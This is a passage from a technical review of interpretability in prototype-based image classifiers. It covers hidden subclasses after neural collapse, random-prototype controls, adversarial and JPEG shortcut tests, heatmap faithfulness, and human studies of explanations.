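Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five, pairing airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. The images kept their real structure, but the labels no longer distinguished the two classes in each pair. If the labels alone determined the latent space, a fully trained network would place airplanes as close to dogs as to other airplanes.

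They trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels and confirmed by the usual measures that it collapsed. They also tracked the average squared distance between vectors for each pair of original classes. Images of the same original class drew together early in training, and the two halves of each merged class approached each other only later. Long after the network had stopped making training errors, airplanes were still closer to other airplanes than to dogs.

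To find out how much of the original division had survived, Yang and colleagues tried to recover it:

1. They took the training images of one merged class and reduced their vectors to two dimensions with t-SNE.
2. They split these points into two groups with k-means, and did the same for the other four merged classes.
3. They used the ten groups as labels to train a new linear layer on the original, full-length vectors.
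4. They tested this layer on the CIFAR-10 test images, matching groups to class names in whichever way gave the highest accuracy.

The result was above 93%, about what a ResNet-18 achieves when it trains on all ten labels. Choosing the best match in the last step helps a little, because the better of the two ways to assign the names in each pair is right at least half the time. A meaningless split would therefore score around 50% instead of 10%, which is still far below 93%.

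t-SNE was used only to propose the groups. The linear layer then separated them in the original latent space, on images that the encoder had never seen, and this separation agreed with labels that people had assigned independently. These checks support the result even though clustering one class at a time magnifies differences that are tiny compared with the gaps between classes.

The distances still differed after 1,000 passes through the training data, and a t-SNE plot of the airplane-and-dog class still showed two groups.

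### Similar subclasses are harder to recover

Merging airplanes with dogs may make recovery unusually easy. The two have so little in common that a network can hardly learn one feature for both, so it has to recognise each separately to give them the same label. Real subclasses usually share features. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) models this case mathematically, with some features common to a whole class and others specific to a subclass. When the labels name the subclasses, neurons that detect the two kinds of feature grow at similar speeds. Coarse labels favour the common features, and the network learns the specific ones less well.

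Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes come in 20 official groups of five. They trained on the 20 group labels. In the plots for one group of vehicles, buses, pickup trucks and trains separated from the rest, but bicycles and motorcycles were mixed, as were crabs and lobsters among the invertebrates. When they formed the 20 groups at random instead, the classes within each group separated much better.

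They got the same result with artificial data, where they could control the similarity directly. They drew points from eight bell-shaped clusters and merged the clusters in pairs, so that each label covered two subclasses. They then divided the average squared distance between points in two subclasses with the same label by the average within a subclass. A ratio near 1 means that the two subclasses are no longer separated. The ratio rose above 1 only when the subclasses were different enough.

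The subgroups that a prototype method is meant to find in a bird species, such as two plumages, are more like bicycles and motorcycles than like airplanes and dogs, so 93% is probably close to the best case.

### Real classes under twenty labels

In a third experiment, Yang and colleagues randomly split each CIFAR-10 class in two, giving 20 labels for ten real categories. The latent vectors first formed ten clusters, one for each category. By the end of training they had formed 20, one for each label, although the two halves of a category stayed closer to each other than to other categories.

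Clusters in a plot may therefore not be real subclasses. A researcher who saw two compact clusters of cats at the end of training might look for two kinds of cat, and a prototype for each would decode or project to a recognizable cat. Testing the encoder on new photographs would reveal the mistake, because the split was random and the encoder could do no better than chance at assigning new cats to the two halves.

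### Where the hidden structure disappears

How well the hidden classes can be recovered depends on the training settings and the architecture. Yang and colleagues tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and some preserved the hidden classes better than others. DenseNet-121 gave similar results to ResNet-18, but VGG did not. In VGG, the two halves of a merged class came together at the same time as the images of each original class, and the network didn't distinguish the halves even early in training. The researchers have no explanation for this.

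The researchers also set k-means to find two groups in each merged class because they knew it contained two subclasses. The experiment does not show that this number could have been found from the vectors alone.

Their theorem covers a narrower case than the experiments. It proves that when a network with one hidden layer is trained on four well-separated clusters that share two labels, two points from the same cluster end up much closer together than two points from different clusters with the same label. But the proof covers training only while the network's activations are still small, so it helps explain why subclasses separate early but does little to explain why they remain separate after the collapse.

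### Hidden subclasses that nobody planted

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, had already looked for hidden subclasses, with a practical aim. A classifier with high average accuracy can fail badly on a small group that the labels don't mention. If it does, Sohoni and colleagues argue, the group must be at least partly separate in the latent space. The prediction depends only on the vector, so two groups with the same distribution of vectors would have the same accuracy. (In Yang and colleagues' experiments, subclasses separated even without a gap in accuracy.)

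They trained ordinary classifiers, reduced the vectors of each class with UMAP, and clustered them. They set the number of clusters automatically, using an adapted silhouette criterion. They then compared the clusters with subclass labels withheld from training. In the table, precision is the fraction of a cluster that belongs to the subclass, and recall is the fraction of the subclass that the cluster contains. The runs column gives the share of training runs that produced a cluster at least this good.

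| Class | Hidden subclass | Share of class | Runs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 5 to 9 | 8s (made rare on purpose) | 1.2% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Water birds | Pictured on land | 5% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Land birds | Pictured on water | 5% | 100% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Benign skin lesions | No coloured patch in the image | About half | 100% | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Benign skin lesions | Needed a biopsy to diagnose | 23% | 70% | 0.77 | 0.92 |
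| Blond people | Men | 6% | 100% | 0.14 | 0.88 |

All of these are well above chance, but some of the clusters would make poor prototypes. If the table's figures are exact, the cluster for blond men would contain about 38% of all blond faces, and 86% of those faces would be women's. A prototype at its centre would most likely look like a woman, so people could not recognise blond men from it, even though the cluster helps to find them.

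The blurring came from the classifier's encoder, because training on hair colour had mostly hidden a division that was present in the photographs. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered the same faces with vectors from BiT, an encoder pretrained on a very large image collection, precision rose to 0.93, with a recall of 0.68. But on the other datasets, the classifier's own vectors led to better results than BiT's.

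The skin lesions are the most convincing case. Many of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. Among the images without a patch, 70% of the runs separated a further group in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in each of the other clusters. Doctors had found these cases harder, and the classifier also did worse on them, scoring 0.875 compared with 0.957 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The clusters therefore captured one division that matters medically and another that has nothing to do with the lesion. Both are real patterns in the data, but a patch prototype would be spurious in the sense used earlier.

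Some of these classifiers had probably not collapsed. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of neural collapse in networks trained on the same bird and face collections and on two text collections, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Subclasses can therefore survive in ordinary practice because training stops before collapse. This is less surprising than their survival in Yang and colleagues' collapsed networks.

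In large models, variation can also persist in directions that the class means don't use. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model that learns to match pictures of organisms with their taxonomic names. In this model, differences within a species persist at right angles to the differences between species. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model has not collapsed. But the standard measure of collapse leaves out variation in these directions, so a network could have the same pattern and still count as fully collapsed.

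Different measures of variability within a class can disagree. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) borrows the idea of a connectome, a map of which parts of a brain are active together, and builds one for each class and layer of a network. Late in training, these maps become more variable within a class while the feature vectors collapse. It is unclear whether the extra variability reflects anything in the images. Repeating the analysis with merged or random labels would be a good way to find out.

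### Random prototypes

Zhu and colleagues also ran a control on the prototypes. They fixed the final layer's weights in the even arrangement before training, so each class had a preset direction independent of the images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the encoder still mapped each class to its assigned direction, with as much collapse and the same accuracy as with learned weights.

García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, found something similar in a network that decodes its prototypes into images. They extended Li and colleagues' digit network to four prototype layers. A small second encoder takes the distances from an image to the first layer's prototypes, and the second layer compares the encoder's output with its own prototypes. Later layers repeat this process. To show a deep prototype as an image, the network works backwards, estimating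 the distances in the layer below and finding a point whose distances to that layer's prototypes fit the estimates. It repeats this until it reaches the image decoder.

The network classified 98.05% of the MNIST test images correctly. The first layer's prototypes decoded into clear digits, but those of the third and fourth layers were blurs that looked almost alike.

García-Cuesta and colleagues then copied the fourth layer's prototypes into a new network with a single prototype layer. They froze these prototypes and trained everything else, and the new network matched the deep network's accuracy. To test whether this accuracy depended on the copied prototypes, they repeated the experiment with frozen random vectors. Contrary to their expectations, accuracy was again comparable, and the random prototypes decoded into sharp pictures. They conclude that the numbers in a prototype have little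 meaning by themselves.

The loss terms R₁ and R₂ explain how this can happen. If the prototypes can't move, the encoder moves the images towards them. Once the encoder has placed some 3s around a random vector, the decoder learns to redraw those 3s and so will draw the vector as a 3 too.

A prototype with random, frozen coordinates can still become meaningful, because training affects which images the encoder places around it. A frozen random prototype among the 3s may be as good an example of a 3 as a learned one. However, the control does show that a sharp picture is not evidence that training discovered a special place in the latent space. Freezing the encoder as well would be a stricter test, because training could then no longer move the encoded images toward the prototypes.

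### A 0 that counts towards "others"

García-Cuesta and colleagues' best-known example comes from the simpler task of telling 0s from all other digits. The last layer of their deep network had four prototypes, two of which looked like clouds, and the network's accuracy was 99.48%. They again copied the prototypes into a single-layer network, which reached 99.83%. One of its prototypes decodes into a clear 0, but they interpret the weights as assigning it 66% to the class "others". The twelve test images nearest to it were all 0s, and the network classified them all correctly.

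García-Cuesta and colleagues calculate the 66% by reversing the signs of a prototype's weights and applying a softmax to turn them into percentages. As in Li and colleagues' network, the weights apply to distances, so the most negative weight marks a prototype's class. With two classes, 66% means that the weight towards "others" is lower by log(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66.

Each unit of squared distance from this prototype lowers the score for "others" by 0.66 points more than it lowers the score for class 0. An image exactly on the prototype has a distance of 0, so the prototype affects neither score. The other three prototypes then decide the class, which is how this prototype's twelve neighbours can all be classified as 0s. For a handwritten 1 at a squared distance of 3, the prototype shifts the balance by 2 points towards class 0, and the other three prototypes have to offset that shift.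 This effect is the reverse of what the picture suggests, but the 0.66 isn't a 66% vote for "others".

The percentage also depends on the scale of the latent space. Doubling every coordinate multiplies the squared distances by four, so dividing the weights by four leaves every score unchanged, but the 66% would become 54%. Halving the coordinates and multiplying the weights by four would make it 93%, and the direction of the preference would stay the same in both cases.

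Sometimes even the direction is open. Suppose the latent space is a line, with prototypes at 0, 1, 2 and 3. For every point z,

z² - 3(z - 1)² + 3(z - 2)² - (z - 3)² = 0

Adding any multiple of 1, -3, 3 and -1 to a class's four weights therefore changes no score, although it can change which class a prototype seems to belong to. At most q + 2 squared distances can be independent in a space with q dimensions. The example of the 0 avoids this problem because it has only four prototypes in ten dimensions, where the limit is 12. But the single-layer network for all ten digits has 15 prototypes in ten dimensions. García-Cuesta and colleagues note that one of them looks like an 8 or a 9 but has its strongest weight towards 0. A different set of weights might have given identical predictions while tying that prototype to another digit.

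Such a mismatch can also occur without freezing or copying prototypes. In Li and colleagues' fully trained network, the weights of the last prototype that looks like a 2, converted in the same way, give 60% to 7, 30% to 8 and only 7% to 2.

An anonymous reviewer of García-Cuesta and colleagues' paper objected that MNIST is "saturated and visually simple" and that the claim of a "structural paradox" needs broader evidence, for example from the bird photographs. The published experiments still use only MNIST. They are enough to show that a prototype's picture doesn't guarantee its role, because that takes only one clear counterexample. They don't show how often this happens on other datasets, and an encoder can probably rearrange ten kinds of digit around random points more easily than 200 species of bird. Another reviewer thought the mismatches could be useful because they may reveal which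 inputs the classifier confuses.

### The right prototypes for the wrong objects

*What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?* (Tao, Won and Choi, 2026) applies a similar control to photographs. It studies a system that learns to recognise objects from a short scan of each one. The scan yields labelled pictures and a 3D model, and the system describes the model's shape with 45 numbers, which are the object's prototype. A large, frozen pretrained encoder, DINOv2-giant, converts each picture into a vector. A small trainable network, called the head, converts that vector into 45 numbers, and the system chooses the object whose prototype matches them best.

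Tao and colleagues compared the real prototypes with random ones, which described artificial shapes, and permuted ones, which were the real lists of 45 numbers, each assigned to the wrong object. Permuting is the cleaner control because it keeps all the angles between prototypes and removes only the link between an object and its own shape. The table gives the accuracy of the head.

| Objects | Real | Random | Permuted |
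|---|---|---|---|
| 28 industrial parts | 56.6% | 56.0% | 55.7% |
| 28 household objects | 45.9% | 42.9% | 43.1% |
| 18 gears, nuts and screws | 90.4% | 88.6% | 88.4% |

The real prototypes had an advantage larger than chance could easily explain only for the household objects (2.8 points over the permuted ones, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 4.7). This advantage didn't appear with a second encoder, or when the system combined the head's score with a comparison to each object's average image vector, as it normally does. The head had learned to turn pictures of one object into the shape of another almost as well as into the right shape. An explanation such as "this is the gear because it has the gear's shape" would have been false for the permuted system, and this would have been hard to tell from the accuracy.

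They also checked that permuting prototypes lowers accuracy when nothing can adapt to the change. For this they used the average image vectors, which the system compares directly with the frozen encoder's output. Permuting these reduced accuracy on the three collections from 56.0%, 39.9% and 80.3% to 2.1% or less. The results differ because the other setup has a trainable part between the image and the prototype, which can learn any assignment the labels specify.

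A prototype's content can still help in some systems. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work on Hyperspherical Prototype Networks, in which arranging the prototypes by the meanings of the classes brought some benefit. Because the effect can differ between systems, each one needs its own control.

### Looking inside the classes

The label and prototype controls both suggest that the small variation left within a class is better evidence of meaningful structure than the coarse layout of the latent space. A flexible encoder can map almost any labelled groups to almost any reference points, so the coarse layout can follow arbitrary labels, and a good match between a class and its prototype may result from training. The labels don't specify the variation within a class, and in some networks it preserves real divisions, such as those between dogs and airplanes or between easy and difficult lesions.

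For a model with ten prototypes per class, a fair test would check whether the prototypes divide new images in a way that matches labels withheld from training, and does so better than a random division or the same clustering in an untrained encoder. Passing would show that the prototypes capture real structure, but not that the classifier uses it. For example, Yang and colleagues' network gives airplanes and dogs the same label and nearly the same scores. A dog prototype in its latent space would represent a real group, but the difference between a dog and an airplane would have almost no effect on the network's decision.

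## Altered images, heatmaps and shortcuts

To find out what a classifier uses, researchers change part of an image and measure how the scores change. If a prototype's similarity score drops sharply when they black out a bird's head, the score depended on those pixels, regardless of what the prototype's picture shows.

### Noise and JPEG compression

Hoffmann and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind on ProtoPNet, using the bird photographs and three different encoders. In the first, they took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as the head. They then chose a place where a match would be absurd, such as the stomach, and searched for noise that made this difference as large as possible:

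(average similarity at the stomach) - (average similarity at the head)

The search took 40 steps, each following the gradient of the difference with respect to the pixels. The noise covered only the patches concerned, and no colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In the examples, the head prototype then matched the stomach with a very high score, although the photograph looked the same to a person and the network still classified the species correctly.

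To measure how often this works, they took 200 correctly classified photographs and tried to move each photograph's five best-matching prototypes to another patch. At least one of the five moved in 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 encoder and in 93.0% with a ResNet-34. One success in five attempts was enough, so the rate for a single prototype could be much lower. The experiment shows that closeness in the latent space doesn't guarantee visible resemblance, but everyday matches may still be right, since noise like this doesn't occur in ordinary photographs.

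The second experiment is closer to something that could happen by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and compressed their training photographs to 20% JPEG quality, as if they came from a different source, so compression became a clue to the species. When they removed the compression from a test photograph, the score of its best-matching prototype dropped sharply. Scores shrank by different factors, so other prototypes then scored highest.

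The table shows how the clue affected accuracy. For the last two columns, the network trained on photographs that each had a 50% chance of being compressed, regardless of species, so compression was no longer a clue.

| Encoder | Ordinary training and test | Clue in training and test | Clue in training only | Random compression, clue in test | Random compression, no clue in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
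| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

When the compression clue was present, the networks that relied on it looked better than the ordinary ones. Without it, ResNet-18's accuracy fell by 35 points. The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the whole loss came from the species whose photographs had been compressed. If those species make up half of the test photographs, accuracy on them fell by about 71 points. The prototypes' pictures didn't help reveal this reliance on compression, because a compressed picture of a bird's head still looks like a bird's head.

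Random compression during training largely solved this problem, although the prototype scores still varied somewhat. The noise was harder to deal with. Adversarial training, which uses images with deliberately harmful noise, cut the success rate to 34.0% for ResNet-18 and 27.0% for ResNet-34. But accuracy also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34.

Some later models build in a similar precaution. PIP-Net, for example, forms its prototypes by matching altered copies of the same image. This should make the prototypes less sensitive to the alterations that the designers chose, but not necessarily to others.

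### From a coarse grid to a heatmap

ProtoPNet draws a heatmap over the photograph to show where a prototype matches. It computes the prototype's similarity to each of the 49 patch vectors, which form a 7 by 7 grid. It then enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph by interpolation, filling in smooth values between the original ones. Finally, it draws the smallest box that contains the highest 5% of the values. ProtoTree, a related model that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, sets every cell except the best match to zero before enlarging the grid.

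A 224-by-224-pixel photograph has 50,176 pixels, so nearly all the detail in the heatmap comes from interpolation. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) warns that non-experts may think the model has assessed each pixel separately.

Enlarging the grid also assumes that its top right cell describes the top right of the photograph. Carmichael and colleagues point out that the method doesn't guarantee this. If the encoder's last step swapped the rows and columns of the grid, every prediction would stay the same, because ProtoPNet uses the best match wherever it occurs. But a match at the top right of the photograph would appear at the bottom left of the heatmap.

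Real encoders don't normally rearrange the grid like this, but they do mix information from different places. A vector's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. A filter that combines 3 by 3 pixels has a receptive field of that size, and a second such filter after it extends the field to 5 by 5. The field grows faster once the encoder reduces the resolution. Carmichael and colleagues calculate an average receptive field of 100% of the image for most encoders used in part-prototype models. The smallest average, for VGG-19, is about 70%. A box around the bird's head may therefore mark a vector that also depends on the tail, the branch and the sky.

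A vector's receptive field includes every pixel that could affect it, however slightly. Whether the heatmaps mislead in practice depends on how strong those effects are. Researchers can measure the effects by altering the image.

### Changing everything outside the box

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) find the highest-scoring prototype for each test photograph and draw a box around the top 10% of its heatmap. They then leave the box unchanged and search for changes to the rest of the photograph that lower the prototype's score as far as possible. If the score depended only on what the box contains, these changes would not lower it.

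They also tried two remedies. One adds a loss term to training. The network processes each training image twice, the second time with everything outside the prototype's region blacked out, and the term penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. The other remedy covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise.

The table shows results on the bird photographs before and after the remedies, using the best variant for each model. The box shift is 0% if the box stays in place and 100% if the old and new boxes don't overlap. ProtoPool shares prototypes between species, and TesNet scores a patch by projecting its vector onto the prototype's direction.

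| Model | Training | Drop in prototype score | Box shift | Accuracy, original photographs | Accuracy, altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Standard | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet | With remedies | 1.7% | 8.5% | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| ProtoTree | Standard | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoTree | With remedies | 1.7% | 20.7% | 82.9% | 78.0% |
| ProtoPool | Standard | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
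| ProtoPool | With remedies | 8.4% | 30.0% | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| TesNet | Standard | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| TesNet | With remedies | 0.1% | 9.0% | 82.6% | 81.5% |

All four standard models depended on pixels outside the box. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the search is designed to find the most harmful changes. These changes may also have been much larger than Hoffmann and colleagues' noise. If both teams measured pixel values from 0 to 1, the limit was 0.4 for these changes and about 0.03 for the noise.

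TesNet seems far more robust than ProtoPNet, and Sacha and colleagues think its similarity function is the main reason, since removing its special loss terms made little difference. But the function also affects how large a drop in similarity appears. If an alteration moves a patch vector from a squared distance of 0.02 to 0.04 from the prototype, ProtoPNet's logarithmic score falls from 3.93 to 3.26, or by 17%. If both vectors have length 1, the same move reduces their dot product, which TesNet uses, from 0.99 to 0.98, or by 1%. Accuracy is a fairer comparison, and the two models differ much less on it. ProtoPNet loses 8.2 points and TesNet loses 5.8.

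The remedies worked well for ProtoPNet without reducing its accuracy, although the extra loss term lengthened training by about 40%. Random masking alone reduced the drop in score from 23.7% to 5.0% on the birds. On photographs of cars, it had almost no effect (28.4% before and 28.3% after), and the drop fell to 1.3% only when masking was combined with the extra loss term. Masking alone may therefore not be enough on a new collection of images, and the test is worth repeating there.

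### Background prototypes that may not be

A misplaced box can also make a sound model look biased. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) compares enlarged similarity maps with two methods that trace the best-matching cell back through the encoder to the pixels. SmoothGrads estimates how sensitive the match is to each pixel and averages the result over noisy copies of the image. Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which Gautam, Höhne and colleagues designed for ProtoPNet, divides the similarity score among the neurons of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

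To test the heatmaps, Xu-Darme and colleagues blacked out the pixels that each method ranked highest, in steps of 0.1% of the image up to 2%, and measured how much of the prototype's score remained. A lower average meant that the method had better identified the pixels that affect the score. They used random heatmaps as a baseline.

For ProtoTree, the enlarged maps did little better than random heatmaps. On the pictures the bird prototypes came from, they left 98% of the score on average, compared with 99% for random heatmaps and 78% for PRP. For a ProtoPNet with a ResNet50 encoder, the enlarged maps did much better, leaving 39%, compared with 77% for random heatmaps and 31% for PRP. ProtoPNet's photographs were cropped to the bird, which makes it harder for any heatmap to miss the bird completely.

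Xu-Darme and colleagues then checked the highlighted patches against outlines of the birds. They counted a patch as background if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the prototypes' own pictures and the second for the matching patches in test photographs.

| Model and encoder | Enlarged map | SmoothGrads | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet50 | 35.4% / 51.9% | 8.7% / 14.5% | 0.5% / 0.5% |
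| ProtoPNet, VGG19 | 15.4% / 23.3% | 11.3% / 19.9% | 10.0% / 16.6% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50 | 2.1% / 8.8% | 0.9% / 6.1% | 1.4% / 8.0% |

In ProtoTree's own heatmaps, a third of its prototypes appear to be based on branches, water and sky. Nearly all of this apparent bias disappears when the heatmaps are made with PRP instead. Someone who trusted the original heatmaps might have discarded the model or pruned dozens of useful prototypes. The reliability of any count of background prototypes, including the five of ten reported earlier for the American goldfinch, therefore depends on the method used to locate them.

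The 0.5% figure means that most of ProtoTree's prototypes aren't purely background, but the model may still use the background. A patch that is one-tenth bird and nine-tenths branch passes the test. When Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted the pixels that PRP ranked highest, 78% of the score remained on average, so much of the score must depend on other pixels, which could include the background. For ProtoPNet with VGG19, one prototype in ten fell on the background even with PRP, so some of that model's bias is probably real.

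A longer version of the paper, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), reports that the 0.5% of ProtoTree's prototypes is a single prototype. It also notes that Gautam, Höhne and colleagues had found the opposite error, in which ProtoPNet's enlarged maps hid a real dependence on an artefact such as a watermark. Imprecise heatmaps can therefore hide a bias as well as wrongly suggest one.

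Xu-Darme and colleagues also used deletion to estimate how large an area matters in practice. With a ResNet50 encoder, deleting less than 2% of the image, about one cell of the 7 by 7 grid, cut the scores of ProtoPNet's prototypes by more than 80%. For ProtoTree, and for ProtoPNet with VGG19, the same drop took around 7%. These areas are far smaller than the receptive fields that Carmichael and colleagues calculated, but the findings are compatible, because deletion shows that a small area is necessary for a high score, while Sacha and colleagues' changes outside the box show that it isn't always sufficient.

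### Smaller receptive fields

Carmichael and colleagues' own solution, PixPNet, limits the receptive field. They cut the encoder off at an earlier layer, before each vector depends on too much of the image, and calculate exactly which pixels can affect each vector. In the heatmap, each pixel gets the highest similarity score of any vector whose receptive field contains it.

Accuracy tends to fall as the receptive field shrinks. With a VGG13 encoder cut after its fourth pooling layer, PixPNet has an average receptive field of 9.7% of the image, roughly 70 by 70 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide, and classifies 75.3% of the bird photographs correctly. With VGG16 cut after its fifth pooling layer, the average receptive field is 52.5% of the image and accuracy is 79.8%. Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only part-prototype network that truly locates object parts. This fits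 the VGG13 version well, but in the VGG16 version a "part" can cover half of the photograph.

They tested their heatmaps by running deletion in reverse. Starting from an image of random pixels, they restored the original pixels in the order given by the heatmap and measured what share of the pixels it took to return the prototype's score to its original value. With the small VGG13 encoder, it took 13.0% for the new heatmaps and 84.1% for enlarged maps.

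On a shortened ResNet50, the new heatmaps needed 72.8% of the pixels, the enlarged maps 97.8% and PRP all of them. Xu-Darme and colleagues found PRP the most faithful method in most of their comparisons, but their test concerns the most important 2% of the pixels, whereas a full recovery also depends on pixels that matter only a little. The recovery test also favours PixPNet's heatmaps, because restoring a vector's entire receptive field restores the vector exactly. These heatmaps are good at marking everything that could have affected a match, but PRP may still be better for finding the pixels that affected it most.

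### Finding real shortcuts

Hoffmann and colleagues planted their JPEG clue, but image collections also contain shortcuts that nobody put there on purpose. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, look for them with a method called prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX). It works on an ordinary classifier after training:

1. For each training image of a class, PCX estimates how much every neuron in a chosen layer contributed to the class score. The result is a vector of contributions.
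2. It fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the class's vectors. The centre of each Gaussian is a prototype, and the training image nearest to it serves as its picture.
3. It illustrates the neurons that matter most to a prototype with images in which they contributed strongly, and marks the relevant regions.

A PCX prototype therefore represents a typical way of reaching a decision. Two photographs of flamingos can belong to different prototypes because the red feathers contributed most in one and the water in the other. If the chosen layer comes just before the class scores, a neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by its weight for the class. For a given class, these weights are the same for every image, so differences between that class's prototypes must come from the images.

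Dreyer and colleagues found several shortcuts in classifiers trained on ImageNet. The most important feature for the class "carton" was a grey Chinese watermark across the whole photograph. A separate cluster of carton images showed cats sitting in boxes, and the classifier used features of cats as evidence for a carton. When Dreyer and colleagues allowed more prototypes, this cluster got its own. Other prototypes showed dogs with tennis balls, and white wolves and lynxes behind fences. Some also revealed labelling mistakes, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat" and buses in the class "passenger car".

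A real group in the data isn't necessarily a good basis for a decision. Photographs of cats in boxes, for example, are a distinct kind of carton picture, and a prototype for them reflects real subclass structure. Treating a cat without a box as evidence for a carton would still be a mistake.

To check whether the prototypes reflect what the classifier uses, Dreyer and colleagues switched off the neurons that mattered most to an image's nearest prototype and measured how far the class score fell. A ResNet-18 scored 14.2 on their scale, compared with 13.1 when the prototypes were made from average activations instead of contributions. The advantage is small, and the test covers many classes at once. A more direct test for the watermark would be to add it to other photographs and see whether the score for "carton" rises.

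Some shortcuts are also much harder to see in a prototype's picture than others. A cat in a box is easy to spot. But one classifier labelled a blurred scene as a "Windsor tie" because many of its training photographs of ties had a low resolution. PCX traced the label to a neuron that responds to blur. A cropped patch from a blurred photograph of a tie would just look like a tie. Illustrating each neuron with several images makes a shared feature such as blur easier to recognise.

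### Keeping shortcuts out of medical models

Shortcuts are a particular concern in medicine, where people may not notice that a highlighted region is irrelevant. In their survey, Le and colleagues list text markers on X-rays, image edges and coloured patches on skin as features that prototypes can learn instead of signs of disease. They see shortcuts as a main reason models often fail to transfer between hospitals, and describe several ways to prevent shortcut learning.

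The simplest way to remove a shortcut is to crop each image to the region of interest before training. Cropping removes a text marker in the corner of an X-ray, but not differences that affect the whole image, such as blur, compression or scanner characteristics.

Another is to specify where in the image the model should find evidence. IAIA-BL, a version of ProtoPNet for mammograms, trains with masks that mark healthy areas, and a loss term penalises prototypes that respond there. The masks require extra work from experts, and the penalty can miss shortcuts when the encoder has wide receptive fields. If the penalty applies to the location of a match in the latent grid, a vector inside the lesion can avoid it and still carry information from a marker elsewhere in the image. An encoder with small receptive fields would help to prevent this. Proto-BagNet, which detects deposits called drusen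 in retinal scans, uses such an encoder.

Designers can also remove shortcuts after training. Nauta and colleagues applied PIP-Net to X-rays and skin photographs so that clinicians could inspect the prototypes and disable any that represented an artefact by setting their weights to zero. This removes the prototype's contribution to the class scores, but part of the shortcut will remain if other prototypes respond to the same coloured patch, or if a lesion prototype is partly sensitive to it. A researcher could check by adding coloured patches to lesion photographs that didn't have them and comparing the scores before and after disabling the prototype.

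### What a changed score can show

If a controlled change to a feature in an image reliably changes the class score, the classifier depends on that feature or on something else that the alteration changed. This is stronger evidence that the classifier uses the feature than a convincing picture is.

The result depends partly on which score the researcher measures. Hoffmann and colleagues added noise that moved a prototype's best match from head to stomach without changing the predicted species, so the explanation can change greatly while the decision stays the same. A prototype's score can also respond exactly as its picture suggests while its weights give it an unexpected role, as with the prototype that looked like a 0 but favoured "others".

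Blacking out part of a photograph removes the feature but also adds a black shape, which can itself affect the score because such shapes may never have appeared in the training data. In Xu-Darme and colleagues' tests, even deletions guided by random heatmaps reduced the score of ProtoPNet's bird prototypes to 77% on average. A drop in score therefore means little unless it is compared with the drop from random deletions.

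In language models, researchers can intervene on a prototype directly instead of altering the text. Yordanov and colleagues did this by blocking the channels of ProtoT's COVID-19 prototypes. Blocking the channels had different effects across three training runs, although the texts that activated the prototypes would have suggested the same explanation in all three.

Even when deleting a bird's head has a clear effect, we don't know what to call the feature responsible, because the deletion removes the head's colour, outline and texture together. Changing only the hue or only the contrast can narrow this down, but researchers can test only the features they think of. The noise that made a stomach match a head prototype contained something the network responded to, but no one could have named it by looking at the photograph.

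## Human studies and interpretability scores

Researchers can delete a bird's head from a photograph to show that a prototype responds to the head, but they have to ask people whether they would expect this from the prototype's picture. Many papers instead report automatic scores, which are cheaper and easier to repeat. Most of these scores measure where prototypes are located in photographs with annotated body parts.

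### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first human study of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, for 19 experiments with 50 people each. Some of the experiments tested heatmap methods. In those on the two prototype models, participants saw bird photographs without species names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

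In one task, participants judged from an explanation whether the model's prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the incorrect ones. With ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%, so its explanations were almost as convincing when the model was wrong. Across all the methods, participants would switch to a model without explanations only if it was more accurate, by an average of 6.2% for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones.

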